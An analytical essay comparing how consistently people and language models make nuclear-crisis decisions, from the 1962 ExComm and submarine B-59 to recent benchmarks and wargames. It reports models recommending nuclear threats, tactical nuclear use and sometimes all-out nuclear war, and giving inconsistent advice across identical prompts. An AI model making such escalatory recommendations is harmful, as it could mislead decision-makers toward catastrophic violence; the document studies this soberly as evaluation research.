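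The advisers were most evenly split on 19 October. Nine had a clear preference by the end of that day's meeting, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Bundy, Taylor, Dillon, McCone and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson wanted an air strike, while McNamara, Rusk, Stevenson and Robert Kennedy wanted or leaned towards a blockade. Under Secretary of State George Ball called himself a waverer. The nine clear preferences give a pairwise disagreement of 0.49, slightly more than the wargame cabinets showed over nuclear alert in their milder crisis. Unlike the wargame teams, these men had been arguing with one another for days, so their positions were not independent.

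New information explains some of the changes in position. By 19 October, photo analysts had judged two missile sites operational. McNamara had said on the first day that he would oppose an air attack once the missiles could be launched, so his support for a blockade fits a rule he had already stated. Taylor drew the opposite conclusion from the same news, because he thought that the Soviets would soon hide the missiles and that this was the last chance to destroy them.

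Robert Kennedy gave moral and practical reasons for moving to a blockade. He said a surprise attack would recall Pearl Harbor and kill thousands of Cubans and many Russians, while a blockade would leave the Soviets room to retreat. The options had also changed since the morning, when Taylor had said that choosing a blockade meant giving up the air strike. By late afternoon McNamara and others were saying a strike could follow if the blockade failed, and Robert Kennedy seized on this.

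Even so, his own position is hard to determine. That afternoon he also said that it would be better for future generations to face the Soviet threat and eliminate it now. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19* lists him in the team preparing the case for attack, so a historian relying on it would count him as a hawk, but the record of the meeting itself does not list him in that team. The meeting record is probably the better source, because the notes were made in 1976 from transcripts of Taylor's spoken report to his fellow Chiefs.

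Bundy's changes of position look most like repeat variation. He favoured a limited strike on 16 October. In a recording made alone late on 18 October, Kennedy recalled Bundy arguing against any action, for fear of a Soviet reprisal against Berlin. The next morning, after what he described as a sleepless night, Bundy argued for an air strike because a blockade would not remove the missiles. The facts had changed little overnight, but he had heard another day of argument and spoken to the president, so even this example doesn't show one person judging exactly the same information twice.

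### What Kennedy chose

Kennedy's main worry was Berlin, where much larger Soviet forces surrounded American troops. On 18 October his brother asked what would happen if the Soviets overran those troops, and Taylor answered that the United States would go to general war. History News Network's *This Is What It's Like in the White House* quotes Kennedy calling a nuclear exchange "the final failure". Around midnight he recorded that he wanted "a limited blockade for a limited purpose".

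The next morning Kennedy explained his reasoning to the Joint Chiefs, in a meeting transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001). If the United States bombed Cuba, he expected Khrushchev to take Berlin, leaving only a nuclear response. If it blockaded Cuba, Khrushchev might blockade Berlin and blame Washington. If it did nothing, the missiles would stay and the pressure on Berlin would come anyway.

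General Curtis LeMay, head of the air force, disagreed with almost every step. He expected no reprisal after an air strike if Washington made clear it would fight for Berlin, and cited the 1958 landing of American marines in Lebanon as proof that the Soviets backed down when challenged. He said a blockade would "lead right into war" and was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Both men thought the missiles had to go, but they disagreed about what Khrushchev would do next, and neither could test his prediction without taking the risk.

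*Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (JFK Library, 1962) records that on 20 October McNamara warned that an air strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles, kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade but also ordered preparations for an air strike within three days. Taylor advised including the aircraft as targets, but Kennedy limited the strike to the missiles and their sites.

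Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, after Kennedy had privately assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey. The peaceful ending doesn't settle the argument between Kennedy and LeMay, because they disagreed about how likely each outcome was, and the crisis played out only once.

### The disagreement aboard B-59

On 27 October, American ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using it. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was on board and helped to calm him. The surviving accounts conflict on when and how this happened.

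Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, described the captain, Savitsky, as furious and wanting to sink the American ships. In his account, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and then decided to surface. According to Peace News, two other officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, agree with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged.

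The National Security Archive's reconstruction (2022) puts the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on, firing their cannon. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer.

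Much of this version comes from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov were on B-59 but did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov witnessed it, but in 1997, in his only known public talk about the incident, he avoided the nuclear question and his own part in the outcome. He said only that a captain in that position might have dived without thinking and treated the situation as war.

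We can be fairly confident that Savitsky gave or began to give the order, and that Arkhipov helped to stop him. This evidence doesn't establish the popular story of a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone refused to fire. The two officers also may not have been judging the same information. If the 2022 version is right, Savitsky was dazzled and trying to get below, while Arkhipov had longer to look.

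### Would another leader have chosen differently?

The Korean War allows a rough comparison between two presidents. In November 1950, after China had entered the war, Harry Truman said publicly that the use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. The following spring he sent bombers and atomic weapons to the western Pacific, but he never used the atomic weapons. Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and discussed atomic weapons more readily. In May his National Security Council accepted in principle a plan that included using them if the war had to be expanded. An armistice followed in July.

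Eisenhower may well have been more willing than Truman to use the bomb, but their circumstances also differed greatly. The American stockpile had grown from about 300 warheads to more than 1,000, some of them suited to the battlefield. Truman's forces had been retreating, and he feared a Soviet attack in Europe. The front was stable and armistice talks were under way when Eisenhower took office, and Stalin died six weeks later. Neither president used the bomb, so comparing only their actions would show no disagreement.

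In *Leaders at War* (2011), Elizabeth Saunders used archives on Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson to trace their beliefs about where threats come from to the years before they took office. Presidents who blamed threats on how other states were governed tended to intervene to remake those states' institutions, while those who blamed other states' foreign policies preferred more limited aims. The study compares a few cases in depth, so it gives no general effect size. But because these beliefs predate the crises, it does address the objection that leaders adopt whatever beliefs suit the current crisis.

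In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis analyzed data on the lives of more than 2,000 heads of government and state since 1875. They found that former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start armed disputes. These correlations don't show that a leader's background causes disputes, since a country that already expects war may prefer a leader with a military background.

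Studying leaders who died in office avoids part of this problem, because a heart attack rarely depends on the state of the country. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after 57 leaders died in office from illness or accident. They estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. They found this effect mainly in autocracies and no clear effect in democracies.

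Their *Hit or Miss?* (2009) examined war, which is closer to a decision about air strikes than economic growth is. It compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, because luck often decides whether the leader dies. Of 298 attempts, 59 succeeded. Killing an autocrat made a move to democracy about 13 percentage points more likely. The results on war were weaker and more mixed, with signs that a leader's death intensified small conflicts and hastened the end of large ones. This is good evidence that individuals can alter a country's course, but it cannot show how often two leaders would choose differently at the same point in a crisis.

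Other scholars explain decisions mainly by circumstances. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition pushes states in similar positions towards similar behaviour, whoever governs them. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) used the missile crisis to show how organisational routines and bargaining between officials shape what a president can choose. The ExComm's discussions give this view some support. The Joint Chiefs agreed on a broad surprise attack, as one might expect of military commanders. Kennedy seemed certain of an air strike on the first morning, and would probably have bombed Cuba if he had needed to decide that day, but discussion moved him away from it.

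But the advisers' official roles don't explain their positions. McNamara opposed the Joint Chiefs even though he was Secretary of Defense, and the Treasury Secretary was one of the most consistent hawks. Robert Kennedy went from supporting an invasion to supporting a blockade while holding the same office.

Historical cases cannot settle the debate, because each crisis happens only once. When two presidents act differently, the difference may come from the presidents, their situations or the day each decided, and we have only one decision from each to compare. Parties, elections and coups also filter out many temperaments before anyone takes office, so the leaders we can observe may differ less than people in general. Their staffs then narrow their options or, as in 1962, widen them.

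### Experts forecasting the same escalation

Because each real crisis is unique, researchers can instead ask many experts about the same hypothetical one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops on possible conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear policy specialists, country experts and forecasters with strong records. In each workshop, participants considered four one-page scenarios set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths.

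Participants estimated the probability that a crisis would escalate from each threshold to the next. After the opening incident, the thresholds were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants could also add probabilities for skipping thresholds. They discussed how escalation might happen but did not share their estimates with each other.

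For one China scenario, estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state ranged from roughly 9% down to about 1 in 10²¹, a difference of twenty orders of magnitude.

Part of this range comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance arrives at one in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement at each step thus becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The Carnegie researchers also doubt that people mean anything different by one in 10 billion and one in a quadrillion, and they acknowledge that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities. They therefore measured the spread between the 15th and 85th percentiles, which excludes the most extreme answers, but it still covered many orders of magnitude.

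The experts disagreed about how a crisis would escalate as well as about the risk of an attack. Assuming a crisis ended in an attack on an American state, participants gave their favoured path to it an average probability of 70–75%, but the group had between five and eight different favourites for every scenario. In one North Korean case, one participant was almost certain that the crisis would go straight from the opening incident to the attack, while another was certain that it would pass through every step.

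They also disagreed about whether the original dispute would still matter after the first nuclear weapon exploded. They agreed more about controlling a nuclear war. In about two-thirds of the answers, a nuclear conflict was most likely to stop after the adversary's regional use and least likely to reach an American state. Professional background did not predict who gave high or low estimates.

An earlier exercise suggests that forecasters also disagree widely about simpler scenarios. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear detonation over London. Their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million, which the Carnegie researchers round to seven orders of magnitude. Forecasters normally improve by checking their estimates against events, but nuclear use has been too rare for anyone to do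 so.

Such probability estimates can't be compared directly with the ExComm's split over an air strike, because that split was about what to recommend. The Carnegie researchers quote a history of the missile crisis in which the hawks chose whatever seemed most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves chose whatever minimised that risk. A hawk and a dove could therefore agree on every probability and still recommend different actions. Conversely, two advisers who put the risk of nuclear war at one in a million and one in a trillion might well give the same advice. Much smaller proportional differences matter when the risk is higher. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state during the war in Ukraine, treated even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use as a grave concern.

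## How much does a model's choice vary when the crisis stays the same?

Researchers can give a language model the same crisis as often as they like, but they can't rerun a historical one such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The largest set of repeated trials comes from the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues built from 151 short scenarios. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal during a war. The model advises that country and picks one of five options: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

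Seventy-six scenarios concern escalation of this kind. The other 75 cover arms control agreements, other states' nuclear programmes and the decision to build nuclear weapons, with 25 on each. Varying the countries and adding sentences turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times at temperature 1, producing about 380,000 responses.

### Five answers to the same prompt

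All five runs gave the same answer on 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. Both figures compare runs of the same prompt, so differences between countries do not inflate the disagreement.

| Model | All five runs identical | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 13% |
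| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 20% |
| All models | 43% | 24% | 14% (average) |

Some of the disagreements are minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. On 53% of prompts, all five runs stayed within one tier (no escalation, conventional force or nuclear force). But on 11% of prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another.

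From the nuclear column, we can estimate how often two runs of the same model on the same prompt disagree about choosing a nuclear option. When a model's five answers to a prompt are mixed, 4 or 6 of the 10 pairs disagree. Answers are mixed on 24% of prompts, so two runs disagree between 10% and 14% of the time. The range is 5–8% for Gemini and 17–25% for DeepSeek. Two answers drawn at random from all models and prompts would disagree about 25% of the time, so roughly half of the disagreement remains even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

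Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and Claude never chose nuclear use. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%), but it also chose nuclear use most often (1.9% of its answers).

GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and were the least consistent. Of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, 78% came from prompts that got a non-nuclear answer in at least one other run. Someone who asked DeepSeek only once could easily get the wrong impression of what it usually recommends.

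Consistency also depended on the subject. All five runs agreed on 65% of arms control prompts, 63% of prompts about other states' programmes and 99% of prompts about building nuclear weapons. Arms control questions have two options and escalation questions have five, which explains part of the difference in consistency between them. But the models' ranking also changed. ERNIE was the second most consistent on escalation and the least consistent on arms control, where its five runs agreed on 48% of prompts.

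In its summary *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, warns against reading the results as a ranking of which models are fit to advise on nuclear decisions. The results also apply only to the model versions tested.

Adding pressure to the prompt affected the answers much less than changing the country the model advised. Some versions of the prompt added that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. These additions raised the share of nuclear answers by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. By comparison, GLM chose a nuclear option in 13% of its answers when it advised the United States and in 55% when it advised North Korea.

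### Did the answer menu create some of the disagreement?

Jensen and colleagues reshuffled the options on every run, so the 43% figure mixes the randomness of sampling with any effect of option order. Five options can appear in 120 orders, which means two runs of the same escalation prompt almost never gave the model identical text.

On escalation, all eight models showed only small preferences for particular positions, though these were statistically significant. With almost 30,000 answers per model, even a slight preference is detectable.

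Position preferences were larger on arms control, where Llama chose the second of two options 65% of the time. It would reach that figure if it automatically picked the second option on 30% of questions and ignored order on the rest. On those 30%, reshuffling the options would by itself make all five runs agree only about 6% of the time. Llama's five runs agreed on 49% of arms control prompts, while those of Gemini, which showed no position preference, agreed on 86%. Position preference and inconsistency are only loosely related, since DeepSeek had only a slight preference and its runs still agreed on just 57%. Inconsistency may also lead to position preference, because a model with no clear favourite could choose by position instead.

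Even totals for each position don't rule out order effects, because a model might favour the first option on some prompts and the last on others. Repeating the prompts with the options in a fixed order would separate the effect of order from that of random sampling. Average agreement would then stay the same or rise, so 43% is a lower limit for these models when the order is fixed.

A menu may also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. To test this, Jensen and colleagues reran 17 prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked any model that chose it to describe its alternative. The eight models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms control responses. All 14 arms control alternatives proposed conditional cooperation.

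On escalation, 8 of the 12 alternatives combined several measures, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A model that favours a combination has to pick one part of it from the normal menu, and may well pick a different part on the next run, so some of the measured inconsistency could come from the menu format.

The two experts who wrote the scenarios compared all 40 alternatives with the listed options, without knowing which model had produced them. At least one expert chose the model's usual answer as the closest option for 28 alternatives, but both did so for only 20. When models chose a listed option, 77% of their choices matched their usual answer. In the main experiment, escalation runs matched the most common answer to their prompt between 75% and 82% of the time, so the extra option doesn't seem to have changed the other answers much. This is a rough check because it covers only 17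 prompts.

### What happens over a whole game?

Tests that ask a model for a single answer leave out the opponent's reply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 matches. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

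Claude's highest action in a match was typically 850, a threat to strike major cities, and it never reached 1,000. Gemini varied more, winning some matches without using nuclear weapons but deliberately choosing all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn in another. The paper gives the interquartile range of Gemini's highest actions, the spread of the middle half, as 338 points in the main text and 244 in an appendix.

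GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the type of game. Its median highest action was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in matches without a deadline and 900 in matches with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the matches without a deadline and in all eight with one.

Part of that jump came from a rule that simulated accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times by accident, after choosing 950 in one match and 725 in the other. If we count the actions it chose, the median with a deadline falls from 900 to about 790, still far above 175.

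It is harder to say how much of the change came from the deadline itself. The matches without deadlines involved wavering allies or a shift in the balance of power. Those with deadlines included an expected nuclear first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, and the prompt for the plot included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario. He also reports that GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the first-strike crisis when nothing enforced the deadline. That would be good evidence that time pressure mattered, but his list of matches without deadlines doesn't include that crisis.

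The models varied widely in how far they escalated, but none chose a concession in roughly 650 choices. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The prompts may explain much of this refusal. Several included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or bring further challenges, and the player with more territory at the end won. A model that followed these instructions closely had little reason to concede.

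The opponent, scenario and accidents changed between Payne's matches, so the matches don't measure repeat variation the way the benchmark does. In the scenario about wavering allies, a match between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended after 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond 125 in 40 turns. With only one match of each kind, we can't tell how much either result would change in a replay.

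*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with much less escalation. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute, and the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

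This suggests that assigned goals may cause some of the escalation in other games. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have suggested instead that models escalate because they learn from texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson do not claim to have settled the matter, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves. They propose varying these two features separately over a few hundred runs of one fixed model version.

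They also point out that running one model repeatedly measures its behaviour precisely but cannot reveal its bias, just as weighing a steak a hundred times won't reveal a faulty scale. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the simulated world. This consistency probably reflects the history books more than the situation in the game.

### What about written advice?

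Staff who consult a model will often want a written recommendation rather than a multiple-choice answer. Shrivastava and colleagues studied free-form answers in 2024 with the Taiwan Strait game. They ran 20 simulations per model at temperature 1, collected 20 answers in each, and compared the answers with their text-similarity score. All five models exceeded the 0.25 threshold for a difference in meaning. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least.

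The answers became more alike after the ship misfired, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer sensible responses than a general rise in tension. Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference for most models.

Lower temperatures reduced the variation, but even at 0.2, each of the four OpenAI models gave answers that differed between runs by more than one would expect from texts with the same meaning. Rewording the briefing at temperature 0 produced about as much variation as sampling at 0.2 for three of these models, and less for GPT-4.

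The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that equivalent wordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling does. The detailed results don't support this at any temperature tested, the lowest of which was 0.2. For most models, replacing the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8, but those changes could justify different advice.

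Newer models still give different answers to the same question. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave the same answer all five times on fewer than half of the escalation prompts, even though they had only five options. It is unclear whether models have become more consistent since 2024, because one study scores the similarity of texts and the other counts choices.

### Can users make a model steadier or less escalatory?

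Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested changes that any user could make. They adapted a wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which one model plays eight countries for 14 days and chooses from 27 actions. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran the game ten times per setting.

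| Change | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.01 also narrowed the range of scores, from roughly 1–12 to 1–5. Both prompts told the model to write private thoughts about strategy before it acted. Nuclear actions, which were already rare, disappeared with the de-escalation prompt. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the average by only 8%, but it narrowed the range from almost 12 points to 7.

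Unlike a prompt about de-escalation, a lower temperature makes whichever answer was already most likely even more likely. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing an escalatory action and a 40% chance of choosing a mild one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of escalation to 69%. The lower setting probably helped Mistral because its most likely actions were mild, but it could make another model more consistent and more aggressive.

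The prompts tell the model what to consider, so there is more reason to think they would reduce escalation in general. But Elbaum and Panter tested them on one small model in one game, and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their objectives. GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's matches also suggests that a model that seems restrained in one scenario may escalate sharply in another. Elbaum and Panter's results show that simple settings matter, but are too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

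### No human players

None of these studies tested people on its scenarios. Shrivastava and colleagues took theirs from an earlier experiment that included human experts, but tested only models. Payne compared his models with theories of strategy and the historical record. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting a human baseline in future work, which they say would need answers from a wide range of people because experts can disagree starkly.

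To judge whether 43% agreement across five runs is high or low for a single adviser, researchers would need the same experts to answer the same scenarios again, ideally after forgetting their first answers. Few experts would sit through five rounds, so it would be more practical to run two and measure how often the two answers to a scenario differ.

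## What happened when people and models played the same crisis game?

The Taiwan Strait scenario that Shrivastava and colleagues gave to language models began as a wargame for people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play it in 48 teams. They then gave three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) the same briefing and had them simulate teams. Newer models have since replaced all three, but few other experiments have run the same crisis many times with both expert teams and models.

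### The Taiwan Strait game

The game takes place in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan, and they fire light weapons at a helicopter on its way to a damaged destroyer. The players act as deputy cabinet officials. The president's first priority is to protect American lives, followed by limiting damage to the ships and then avoiding escalation. The commander wants to switch on a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire without a human.

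In the first move, teams tick any of seven orders, which range from holding fire at all costs to firing on nearby Chinese vessels. Three of the orders concern how much control humans keep over targeting and firing. Before the second move, the system kills Chinese fishermen, whatever the team recommended. Teams then tick any of 14 responses, which include diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations, a draft and an invasion, but no nuclear option.

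Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied three facts. The system's accuracy was either 70–85% or 95–99%, its crew had either basic or thorough training, and China either called for calm after the deaths or claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan. An average of six human teams played each of the eight resulting versions of the game. Each model configuration played every version ten times, for a total of 80 games.

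Each run simulated a whole team. The model received descriptions of six players, based on the real players' survey answers, and an instruction to match human behaviour as accurately as possible. It wrote a conversation between the players and then filled in the team's choices.

### How many choices matched?

For each of the 21 actions, the researchers tested whether simulated teams chose it significantly more or less often than human teams did. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

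The oldest model came closest to the experts by this count, which gives every action the same weight, so a match on gathering foreign intelligence offsets a mismatch on firing at Chinese vessels. GPT-3.5 ordered fire on those vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the other models. It also called up civilian reserves 52 points more often than GPT-4 and 59 points more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4 took a defensive military position 42 points more often than GPT-3.5. Each rate comes from 80 games, so chance can't explain gaps this large, and a staff that switched from one of these models to another would have received noticeably different advice.

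The version of *Human vs. Machine* presented at a 2024 conference had only 107 players in 21 teams and left out GPT-4o. In that version, GPT-3.5 matched the human rates on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8. Both models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. GPT-3.5 also set the new weapon to fully automatic fire more often than people did, while GPT-4 more often let the weapon choose targets but had a human do the firing. After the fishermen's deaths, both models were more likely than people to expand defence production and to offer economic incentives. The actions on which the models differed from people changed once more human teams had played.

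The number of matches rose with the larger human sample, which is surprising because more data makes real differences easier to detect. If the human rates had stayed the same, the number of matches should have fallen or held steady. Unless something else in the analysis changed, the new teams moved the human averages closer to the models'. Twenty-one teams were apparently too few to establish how experts play this game.

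The human average may also depend on where the players come from. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, later told the Hoover Institution that about 300 people had played. She said that in her games generally, Americans tend to start by gathering intelligence and buying time, while some foreign groups make a more aggressive first move.

### Were the models more aggressive than the experts?

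Jensen and colleagues summarize the study as showing that models can be more aggressive than experts. This is accurate, but the result depends on how the researchers ran the model.

Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness by counting a team's aggressive actions, subtracting its de-escalatory ones and adjusting for the number of actions. They also varied the length of the simulated conversation, in blocks of about 350 words. Longer conversations made all three models more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human score, which implies that they were less aggressive than the experts without any conversation. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts when the conversation was long enough.

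Longer conversations made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more like people on one measure, but also led them to tick more actions, which took them further from the human average. The researchers chose three blocks for the main comparison after seeing these results. The match counts may therefore slightly overstate how well the models would match people in a real crisis, where users would have no human answers to tune the settings against.

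The aggressiveness score is rough. Twelve of the 14 options in the second move count as aggressive, including foreign intelligence and "preserve status quo/deter", and only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. The researchers call the classification subjective and use it only to compare groups.

More worryingly, GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of the three was to avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-4 was 24 points less likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon", and GPT-4o was 10 points less likely. This may be because the models gave most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. We can't tell whether people would have reacted the same way, because every human team received the priorities.

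### A team that never argues

The simulated officials hardly ever disagreed. In the sample conversations, nearly every character speaks once, names a preferred option and agrees with the others, and then the chair announces a consensus. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion did not change this, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote somewhat better discussions than GPT-3.5.

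The length of the conversation affected the model's choices. It should not have if the model had already settled on an answer and written the conversation to fit, so the conversation itself influenced the choices, even if it contained little real debate.

Changing the mix of professions, ages and genders in the descriptions of the players made no significant difference to any action. Even describing everyone on the team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to either move, for any of the three models.

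With 80 games on each side, a standard test could miss a difference of up to about 15 percentage points on an action that roughly half the teams choose, so the personas may have had a small effect. But a team of sociopaths should differ from a team of pacifists by far more than that. The result is therefore good evidence that the descriptions had little effect on these models' choices when used in this way, and that the varied backgrounds in the prompts added little variety among the simulated teams.

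### From the first move to the second

An expert team that starts out aggressive will probably stay aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by calculating how often teams were aggressive in the second move, depending on how they had played the first. The last column shows the pairwise disagreement among teams that began with restraint, calculated with the usual formula.

| Players | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move | Disagreement after a de-escalatory first move |
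|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 94% | 65% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 0.24 |

Most teams that began with restraint turned aggressive, whether the players were people or models. They had some reason to, because by then the fishermen had died and, in half the versions of the game, China had claimed the waters and airspace around Taiwan. A team could also be counted as aggressive without attacking anyone, because so many of the options were classed that way.

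The human figure of 65% has a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 78%. GPT-4's interval, 63% to 83%, overlaps with more than half of it, so this table doesn't show whether GPT-4 differs from the experts. The intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o begin at 76% and 78%, so those models probably do differ from the experts.

The first move predicted the second about as well for GPT-4 as for people. Among human teams, an aggressive start raised the chance of an aggressive second move by 29 percentage points, compared with 26 for GPT-4, 13 for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4o. In people this probably reflects lasting attitudes. A model's run has no history before the game, but the first move stays in the text the model continues from, so the run can continue the way it happened to start.

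The last column is the closest thing in the published results to a comparison of how much the human teams and the models varied. Two human teams that began with restraint would disagree about whether to turn aggressive 46% of the time, compared with 24% for two such runs of GPT-4o. On this one coarse choice, the experts varied more than at least two of the models.

These results don't show how consistent the people or the models would be if asked the same question again. The second move presents a new situation, so a team that changed its approach may have been responding sensibly to events.

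### Does a matching average mean a matching spread?

Each action is a yes-or-no choice, so if every team reads the same briefing, the share of teams that choose an action determines how much they disagree about it. This may seem to imply that GPT-3.5 matched the human spread on 16 of the 21 actions.

But the match counts pool the eight versions of the game. A model whose answer depends only on China's behaviour can have the same pooled rate as human teams that are split within every version, even though the model always gives the same answer to the same briefing.

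In the conference version of *Human vs. Machine*, the human teams and the models both changed their answers depending on how China behaved, but only the models clearly changed theirs depending on how accurate the new weapon was. The human teams' answers tended the same way, but 21 teams were too few to confirm the effect. Some of the spread in the models' pooled answers therefore came from differences between the briefings.

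A "match" also means only that the test found no difference. With 48 teams and 80 runs, rates near 50% have to differ by about 18 points for a standard test to detect the difference. The problem is more serious for rare actions. If two of the 48 expert teams ordered an attack and the model never did in its 80 runs, the action would probably still count as a match.

Even if people and models chose each action equally often, that wouldn't show that they form the same plans. For example, half the human teams might combine diplomacy with a military deterrent while the other half use neither. A model might choose only diplomacy in half its runs and only the deterrent in the rest. Both groups would choose each action 50% of the time but have no plans in common.

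Lamparth and colleagues compared whole plans in one chart. They turned each game into a list of 21 ones and zeros, then used linear discriminant analysis to find the two-dimensional view that best separates the groups. The human and model games overlapped heavily, and both were separate from lists filled in at random.

This is decent evidence that the models' plans resembled human plans in general. But ticking options at random is an easy standard to beat, since the resulting plans would include an invasion half the time. A plot chosen to separate groups also discards most of the variation within them, so overlapping clouds of points can't show that people and models vary equally.

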